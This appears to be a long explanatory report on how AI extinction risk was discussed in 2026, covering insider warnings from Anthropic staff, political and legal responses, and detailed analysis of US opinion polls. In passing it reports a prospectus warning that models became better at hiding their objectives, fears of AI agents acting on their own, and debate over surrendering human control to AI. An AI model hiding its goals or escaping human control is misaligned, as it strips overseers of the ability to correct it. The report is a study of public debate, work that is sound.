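Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something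 similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Hubinger soon qualified his reply. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Many people who repeated the 10 percent figure left out his qualification.

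Hubinger and Marks were senior employees who spoke under their own names while still at the company, and Hubinger gave a probability, a deadline and a judgement of his employer's readiness. None of this was entirely new. Serving executives had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, and Amodei had given his own estimates while running the company. But earlier employees who criticised their companies had mostly either left first or stayed anonymous. In June 2024, for example, 13 people who worked or had worked at leading AI companies published an open letter on the right to warn the public, and the four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

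| Warning | Position of those who gave it | Named? | What they said about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Included serving executives and staff | Yes | Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Had just left OpenAI | Yes | Safety had come second to products |
| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | Mostly former staff, some still serving | Seven of 13 | Loss of control could result in extinction |
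| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Serving staff and executives | Yes | Capabilities could outrun human control |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Serving head of alignment research at Anthropic | Yes | More than a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, and no plan yet |

These statements are first-hand evidence of what a few people believe and feel able to say, but much weaker evidence about "the people building AI" in general. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work for the company that has most publicly associated itself with safety, and Coxon said OpenAI's staff were different. Nobody has published a survey that tests Marks's claim about seniority.

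The 10 percent figure also sounded more extreme than it was. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean roughly 80 to 90 percent. If the House of Lords committee meant the same when it judged that existential risks were highly likely not to appear within ten years, it left a 10 to 20 percent chance that they would. Its members may have been speaking loosely. Even so, a politician can present much the same number as a reason for calm or as an emergency. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside an AI lab 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had said that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

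### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes part of the difference to anger about data centres. People who already disliked the industry were more willing to believe the worst of it. Opposition to data centres was barely a political issue when Hinton left Google, but it had become a majority view by early 2026.

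Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can start with something as trivial as which accounts share a post first, and it spreads true claims as readily as false ones. If this is what happened, the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma or Hinton. The explanation fits the fact that Coxon's argument was an old one, but it doesn't easily explain the replies from Hubinger and Marks, who already knew the arguments and had private information about the models.

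### Congress, the courts and the White House

Politicians in both American parties responded within about two days. Axios quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing. Ted Cruz, who had described a Chinese victory in AI as "catastrophic", called the risk "scary as hell" and said guardrails were needed. His reaction is the most telling because he had long argued for faster AI development, though he did not say he had stopped wanting to beat China.

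Two days after the resignation, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that Cruz was preparing a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. Gold's sources thought no other bill had a chance of passing before 2027. By 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

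None of the three bills had become law. Legislators can now evidently sponsor a bill against extreme dangers from AI without being ridiculed, but only votes can show whether a majority will accept costs to industry to reduce those dangers.

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to stop further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit gives companies a new reason to be cautious in public, because executives' candid statements about extinction may now be used as evidence against their companies.

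The Trump administration was much less receptive than Congress. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down, Trump called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" and described Coxon's message as every fear about AI gathered into one well-written tweet. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use, which may have affected his view of anyone connected with the company.

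On 29 September Trump had lunch with the heads of most of the leading AI companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that he and the company heads signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of the technology, and that he praised the industry's "self-policing". He also promised never to stifle AI, which he insists on calling "super intelligence", the term that the people who had asked him to slow down use for the danger.

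Trump's main reason was that the United States was ahead and should stay there. That is an argument about policy, and someone who put extinction risk at 10 percent could still make it. But it keeps the risk off the agenda, because an official who has ruled out slowing down has little reason to discuss its size.

### Company leaders, sceptics and the share sale

Company leaders no longer had a common position. In September Amodei published a plan to give independent evaluators passes, laptops and offices inside AI companies, and to have democratic governments help coordinate a slower pace. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", although he stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg thought that each company should look after the safety of its own products,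 and that market forces would push it to do so. But his chief scientist had signed the July letter, which said that competition made it hard to slow down.

In July, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Later, two days after Coxon resigned, he told investors that the industry talked so much about cybersecurity because it was about to launch products, and asked what better way there was to create demand than "to create a problem". Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that he sells more chips when AI grows quickly and governments leave it alone. His remark to investors was about cybersecurity, so it does not show that he thought others in the industry were inventing an extinction risk to win customers.

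Other sceptics focused less on motive. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills every human. Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had made such claims before. In Newport's view, anyone who believed what Hubinger had written should have found it unacceptable to carry on.

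The charge that warnings serve the companies that give them was unusually concrete in September, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from raising the price. That is a good answer in his own case, but it does not cover colleagues who stayed. The warnings were also risky for the company, since David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, promptly demanded that Anthropic suspend the sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

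In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes further warnings that models had become better at hiding their objectives and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

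Companies must tell investors about serious risks, and lawyers tend to list everything that might later lead to a lawsuit. The passage is therefore poor evidence of either a marketing plan or sincere belief. It does show that extinction is now mentioned in disclosures to investors, where science fiction would be out of place.

The warning in Anthropic's prospectus did not deter investors. The company began trading on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, and its shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The buyers may still have believed the risk was real. Someone who expects a 10 percent chance of extinction gains nothing by refusing the shares, because the money saved would be as worthless as the shares if humanity died out.

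### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November the argument among AI companies turned to whether people should give up control on purpose. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show a machine is safer, it makes little sense to insist on a human driver. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

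Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI called the expectation of a handover "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, but added that not all of them welcome it. Amodei denied holding the view. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and insisted that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

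The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A city that lets software drive its buses can reverse that decision the next year, but a society that lets AI systems run its courts, army and economy might not be able to. Permanently losing control in this way would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone had agreed to it and nobody died. The dispute therefore brought a neglected part of existential risk into the news, although neither side said much publicly about how to keep a handover reversible.

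The dispute also showed a familiar pressure to say less. Some AI leaders told Mills privately that talk of turning decisions over to machines was feeding the public backlash against the industry. Executives in 2026 worried that the public would take such talk seriously, whereas in 2023 people who feared AI had worried about looking foolish.

### Newsrooms and universities

The press changed how it treated the risk more than any government did. In 2023 editors had treated a question about everyone dying as a joke, but they later gave Coxon's warning extensive coverage. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, complained that a "random guy" had appeared on nearly every television channel as an expert. Journalists who took the warnings seriously did not always scrutinize them. Axios said the insiders' warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", then argued that it would be reckless not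 to take them seriously because the insiders had seen unreleased models, which left readers to take the insiders' word for it.

Academic journals had not retreated from the subject as politicians had. In May 2024 Hinton, Bengio and 23 co-authors, including the Beijing-based AI researcher Andrew Yao, warned in the leading journal Science that unchecked AI development could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". The House of Lords committee called such fears exaggerated in the same year. One paper by very famous scholars does not show that a junior researcher could safely choose the same subject, and there is little direct evidence on whether one could.

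### Outside the United States and Britain

The Chinese government put loss of control into an official document in the same months that Western officials were dropping the subject. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed, among many other risks, the possibility that AI might one day seek power and try to seize control from humans. The framework did not treat this as a leading concern, and it was a technical document rather than a public speech. Still, it is evidence against the common assumption that only people in California and London discuss the subject.

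The researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call talk of extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because the concern was decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He also conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product (transcript, openparliament.ca). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called in September 2026 for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety "before it is too late" (Fortune, 2026). He could have been referring to extinction or to many lesser harms.

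News of Coxon's resignation travelled widely. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) put the extinction claim in its headline. The report below it, from the French agency AFP, included Hubinger's statement that current models pose a low risk. In South Korea, 정's *트럼프, AI 수장들과 회동⋯'속도조절론' 머리 맞댄다* (2026) described the White House lunch as a dispute over how fast to develop AI and how closely to supervise it, and did not mention extinction. It quotes the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, who opposed a pause for fear of falling behind China but accepted some need for oversight.

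These examples are too few to show what people in Delhi, Seoul or Beijing can say without ridicule, and the Indian and Korean articles are both about events in the United States. International summits offer a slightly better comparison. Hosts changed the summits' titles from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and then "Impact" in New Delhi in February 2026. That change began well before the warnings of that September. Trump has since said that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026), which makes it harder for any host to put extinction back at the centre of an agreed text.

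## What opinion polls find

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but the size of that majority depends on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Earlier that month, the London research company Public First polled Americans for the news outlet Politico, and about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same week, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which need not mean extinction.

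The polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about extinction on 3 April 2023, days after the open letter calling for a pause. In 2025 it asked a different question for Yahoo, and Android Central reported the answers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, ran its own poll in April 2023, partly to check YouGov's findings. After the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk* that May, Rethink Priorities and the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours tighter regulation, each asked Americans whether they agreed with it. In the table, quotation marks enclose a pollster's exact words.

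| Date | Pollster | Sample (US) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Concern "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| June 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Adults | Agreement with the Statement on AI Risk | 59% agree |
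| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute | Voters | Agreement with the Statement on AI Risk | 70% agree |
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov | Adults | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico and Public First | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| September 2026 | CBS News | Adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
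| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### How wording changes the answer

In the Politico poll, 17 percent of respondents called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. A newspaper could therefore truthfully put 17, 37 or 63 percent in its headline, depending on which groups it combined. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. It would be misleading to report the remaining 78 percent, because that figure includes about 15 percent of respondents who belong to none of these groups, some of whom probably had no opinion.

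About two fifths of the people counted in the 63 percent figure chose "moderate", and nobody knows what probability they had in mind. One might have meant 2 percent and another 40 percent. Landymore's headline that most Americans are "terrified" goes well beyond what respondents told the pollster.

Pollsters get higher numbers when they ask how concerned people are than when they ask what people expect. In the month when 46 percent told YouGov they were concerned, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. It also estimated that 72 percent worried about AI little or not at all. The two polls are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the median AI researcher's figure for existential risk, can reasonably call it unlikely and still be very concerned.

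Even two questions about likelihood can give very different results. In a second poll that April, YouGov found that 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, twice the Rethink Priorities figure for the next 50 years. "Somewhat likely" is an easier answer to choose than "moderately likely", and the 50-year limit excludes people who expect extinction only later. Results still varied widely in 2026, when 27 percent of voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

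The choice of verb also matters. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll found that 76 percent of voters believed AI "could eventually pose a threat" to humanity's existence. Quinnipiac similarly asked only about future systems "potentially" threatening human survival. A person could agree with either statement while expecting humanity to be fine. Yahoo asked about a much stronger claim, that AI *will* destroy humanity, and the 53 percent who thought this at least somewhat likely are in some ways a more striking result than Quinnipiac's 73 percent.

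Some poll questions combine dangers that have little in common. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether people could use AI dangerously in the next few years, giving as examples developing weapons of mass destruction and blackmailing users. Sixty-three percent said yes. Some of them may have been thinking only of blackmail, so the result is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe.

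Agreement with the Statement on AI Risk is also easy to misread. One organisation polled adults and the other voters, so the 11-point gap between their results doesn't show that support grew over the summer of 2023. Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent agreed with the statement, only two months after the poll in which 22 percent thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years. Many of those who agreed therefore probably thought extinction unlikely but worth preventing. Others may have agreed because people tend to accept responsible-sounding statements in polls.

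### Why YouGov changed its question

YouGov's April 2023 poll drew criticism on social media and in the press because its first two questions might have made people more worried before they reached the third. The first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. The second asked about a six-month pause in AI development and quoted the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" from the open letter. The third asked about the end of the human race.

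YouGov polled 1,000 adult citizens again between 7 and 11 April and made several changes at once. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after those on extinction. It began by asking how likely humanity was to end from any cause, over periods from ten years to a million. It then listed AI with eight other possible causes, so that AI did not stand out. Respondents could also say it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and YouGov asked only the others how concerned they were.

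The result was the same, with 46 percent very or somewhat concerned. Ten percent said it was impossible. This is good evidence that the order of the questions had not created the worry. One change could have raised the number while another lowered it by the same amount, but that is unlikely.

In the second poll, the 46 percent concerned about AI placed it fifth of the nine causes. Two thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about world war, while just over half were concerned about a pandemic or climate change. An alien invasion came last, with 25 percent at least somewhat concerned. That result suggests that some respondents may have expressed concern about AI mainly out of politeness, because the question began with "How concerned".

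The answers were also inconsistent. Before the poll mentioned any particular cause, only 43 percent were concerned about the human race ending. Anyone worried that nuclear war or AI will end humanity should also be worried about humanity ending, so the general figure should have been at least as high as the figure for any single cause. YouGov explains this as the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific story more plausible than the general category it belongs to. A vivid cause makes the danger easier to imagine. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. When it asked about AI a few weeks later, 45 percent were. The same fallacy may explain the difference, but sampling error could also account for one that small.

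YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has warned that such panels include some people who answer carelessly or untruthfully. In one test, 12 percent of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Such answers matter most when a percentage is small. They could account for much of the 17 percent who told Public First, also online, that the destruction of humanity was almost certain, but not for most of the 63 percent.

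### What has changed since 2023

The difference between YouGov's 46 percent in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 percent in 2026 does not show that fear of extinction surged, because the pollsters asked different questions. Only asking the same question again can show a change in opinion. YouGov (2023) repeated its original question that November. Later results come from a YouGov survey at the end of 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, a YouGov survey in 2025, and YouGov (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) has a longer series on a broader subject, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

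| Year | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | 37% (November) |
| 2022 | | 38% (December) |
| 2023 | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 52% (August) |
| 2024 | 36% (December) | 51% (August) |
| 2025 | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 50% (June) |
| 2026 | 45% (April) | 52% (June) |

General concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT appeared and has hardly moved since. (Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but not in 2022, so wording cannot explain the jump.) Concern about extinction dipped in 2024 and then recovered. YouGov's recent polls have about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of around 4 points, so the 9-point rise since the end of 2024 is probably real. Americans were about as worried about extinction in April 2026 as when YouGov first asked in April 2023, despite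 three years of warnings, summits and rapid progress in AI. The difference between those two polls is too small to mean anything.

The dip came around the time politicians were saying less about extinction, but with so few poll results, this may be a coincidence. The dip may also have happened because people had used chatbots for a year or two and found them less frightening than they expected.

The total was stable, but concern fell among younger adults and rose among older ones. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. In the spring of 2026 the figures were 43 and 44 percent. Each group contains only two or three hundred people, but sampling error would not normally eliminate a 30-point gap.

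One possible reason is that older people have had time to start using the technology. In 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. If using AI makes the danger easier to believe in, older people's concern would rise as they began using it. But that would not explain why young people became less worried. Interest in AI may also have led people both to use it and to worry about it.

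All the September 2026 polls followed heavily reported warnings. Public First began its interviews five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Quinnipiac's account of its results opens by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Some of the concern in these polls could therefore fade as news coverage does. A drop in 2023 hints at this effect. Support for a six-month pause fell from 69 to 61 percent in about a week on identical wording, although YouGov had also changed the order of the questions.

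Yet the warnings did not noticeably change people's overall opinion of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same share as in March. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI in daily life, since a person can find a chatbot useful at work and still fear what later systems might do.

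### Why liberals became more worried

In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share was 61 percent among liberals and 44 percent among conservatives. YouGov polls usually include only a few hundred liberals, but even with about 300 in each, chance would rarely produce a change of more than 10 points, so the 19-point rise is very probably real.

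Other polls find a difference between the parties, but its size varies. In mid-September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". The gap was much smaller in the Politico poll, where 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. Among YouGov's respondents, liberals have become more worried, while conservatives' level of concern has stayed the same.

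One explanation is that AI has become associated with President Trump, who opposes slowing its development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 67 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. Axios (2026) describes a similar change in attitudes to AI companies. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. On this account, liberals came to distrust the industry and its political allies, and then became more willing to believe that its products could kill everyone.

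Pew's findings on general concern fit this explanation. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that by June 2025 the parties were about equally concerned, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats. Democrats' position relative to Republicans had therefore begun to change more than a year before Coxon resigned.

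Another explanation is that liberals found the warnings more persuasive. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages telling people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This is possible even if liberals trust AI companies less, because people often believe a company they distrust when it admits that its product may be dangerous.

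The timing offers some support for this second account. In YouGov's survey from the spring of 2026, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race, a difference within the margin of error. Clearer Thinking, which publishes online psychological research, had also found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. If liberals and Democrats moved together, most of the gap over extinction opened between April and September, a period that included the July break-in and the warnings from Anthropic staff. But many Democrats call themselves moderates, so liberals could already have been more worried in April.

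The figures could also change without anyone changing their mind about AI. If people who worried about AI became more likely to call themselves liberal, perhaps because they disliked the president's policy, the liberal average would rise. This could explain a few points of the increase, but probably not 19 points in three years.

Researchers could test these explanations in several ways:

- YouGov could publish its earlier results by ideology as well as party, to show when the gap opened. A steady rise from early 2025 would point towards Trump and the companies, and a jump in September 2026 towards the warnings.
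- If liberals simply came to dislike the industry, their worries about job losses and surveillance should have grown as well. A rise only in concern about extinction would suggest that they had responded to the argument.
- A survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly could find out whether individuals had changed their minds or only their political label.
- An experiment could attach the same warning to Trump, a Democratic senator or an AI executive at random. If conservatives became concerned when the warning came from Trump, their lack of movement would have more to do with the messenger than with the claim.
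- Polls in other countries would help too. If left-wing voters in Britain had moved in the same way while right-wing voters had not, American party politics could hardly be the whole explanation.

The evidence so far suggests that political distrust made liberals more willing to accept the warnings, and that the events of 2026 then gave them a reason to. This explanation is plausible, but no published poll has tested it.

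### Stop, slow down or carry on

Few Americans want AI companies to continue at full speed, but more want them to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The CBS News poll also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow.

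In the Politico poll, by contrast, 48 percent chose a pause because AI was already "good enough", while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the possible benefits. Public First apparently offered two positions, so people who would have preferred to slow down had to pick one of them or neither. The poll is therefore not evidence that far more people want to stop than Quinnipiac found. A campaigner who quotes the 48 percent and an executive who quotes the 30 percent could be describing much the same public opinion.

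Among Harris voters, 58 percent supported a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. Even so, slightly more Trump voters wanted to pause than to continue, so the president's position is less popular with them than his party's stance might suggest.

Adding arguments to a question about a pause may make less difference than changing the options. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent when the question mentioned the open letter and its warning of "profound risks", and 60 percent when it also cited critics who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Only about 330 people answered each version, so these differences could be due to chance, and a real effect of a few points could have gone undetected.

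Support for regulation is higher still. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. YouGov's spring survey found that 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 4 percent wanted less. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, using a panel it recruited by random sampling rather than letting people sign themselves up. It found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI.

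These majorities are easier to reach because most questions do not involve a trade-off. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. That ranking suggests which goals people value more, but respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important. A legislator has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. Quinnipiac's question at least included slower development as a drawback, though not what people might lose as a result, such as a new drug or a lead over China.

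People can support slowing AI development without fearing extinction. In its message tests, Engagious found that people supported six policies, including a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Some supporters of a slowdown may be worried about jobs instead. Pew found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was a "train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the motorway near his home. He could answer every question about the pace of AI development the same way as someone who fears superintelligence.

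Most people who want tighter control do not appear to object to AI as such. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), almost half of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 36 percent agreed that its benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it. Like Annenberg's question about government action, these questions measure attitudes to AI in general, not how many people expect it to kill everyone.

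### Fear of people and fear of machines

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This fits a long history of people using new technology against each other. But Quinnipiac didn't specify how much harm, so respondents who chose misuse could have been thinking of deepfake fraud or of an engineered disease. The result therefore doesn't show that most people think extinction is more likely to come from misuse than from loss of control.

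YouGov's spring survey asked about particular dangers, with each respondent rating a random selection of them and everyone answering the question about extinction.

| Danger | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% |
| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% |
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 46% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
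| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% |
| The end of the human race | 18% |

Far fewer people are very concerned about extinction than about harms they can already see, but more are very concerned about declining human oversight than about weapons. The worry about oversight is that machines will gain authority, which could happen without anyone misusing them or any machine rebelling. It is close to the November dispute among company leaders over handing decisions to AI. Similarly, in the Yahoo poll, 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, 10 points more than thought it would destroy humanity. Many people can evidently imagine losing control without everyone dying, and polls limited to extinction don't measure concern about this part of existential risk.

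Fear of misuse may also include fear of the companies. In a Quinnipiac poll, three quarters of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of those in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, and only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. The argument that extinction warnings are a sales technique is popular with critics of the industry, but most of the public does not share it. Public opinion is not evidence, however, that the executives are sincere.

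### Outside the United States

Far less polling on extinction is available from other countries. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, the group that briefs lawmakers on the danger. Sixty percent supported a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI, and 87 percent backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI paid for the poll and campaigns for such laws, so it had an interest in the wording. Respondents may also have supported a ban for reasons other than extinction. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain too, after the same warnings that preceded the American polls.

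Americans are unusually worried about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, tied with Italians for the highest share. The median across the countries was 34 percent, and the share in South Korea was 16 percent. Fear of extinction may vary in the same way, but people in a country could be enthusiastic about AI at work and still fear superintelligence. Pollsters would have to ask about both in the same countries to find out.

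## How much attention the risk gets in news, searches and voters' priorities

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry that AI could threaten humanity, but their answers do not show how often they think about it. News coverage, online searches and polls in which people rank AI against other problems give a better idea of how much attention the risk gets.

### News coverage

The quickest way to measure coverage is to search a newspaper archive for a phrase. In June 2023 a University of Nottingham blogger searched the Nexis database for English-language articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found over 2,000 since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017. This method misses articles that discuss human extinction without using the phrase, and it doesn't show how much else newspapers printed about AI. Researchers measure that with content analysis, sorting a sample of articles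 into categories and calculating the share in each.

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between January and May 2023 and sorted them by hand into themes they developed as they read. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 37 percent of the headlines. This theme is much broader than extinction, and includes both a headline about Elon Musk warning of "annihilation" and one about robots taking people's jobs. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting on 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, so their sample misses nearly all the coverage of it. Headlines also tend to be more dramatic than the articles beneath them.

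*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) covers 5,846 articles from before and after the chatbot's release. The researchers used a program that recognises words associated with particular situations, such as giving a warning or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings became three times as common. Journalists evidently grew more cautious about AI after the release. But ordinary words such as "harm" and "safe" trigger the program's categories, so an article about pupils cheating in exams could count as much as one about human extinction.

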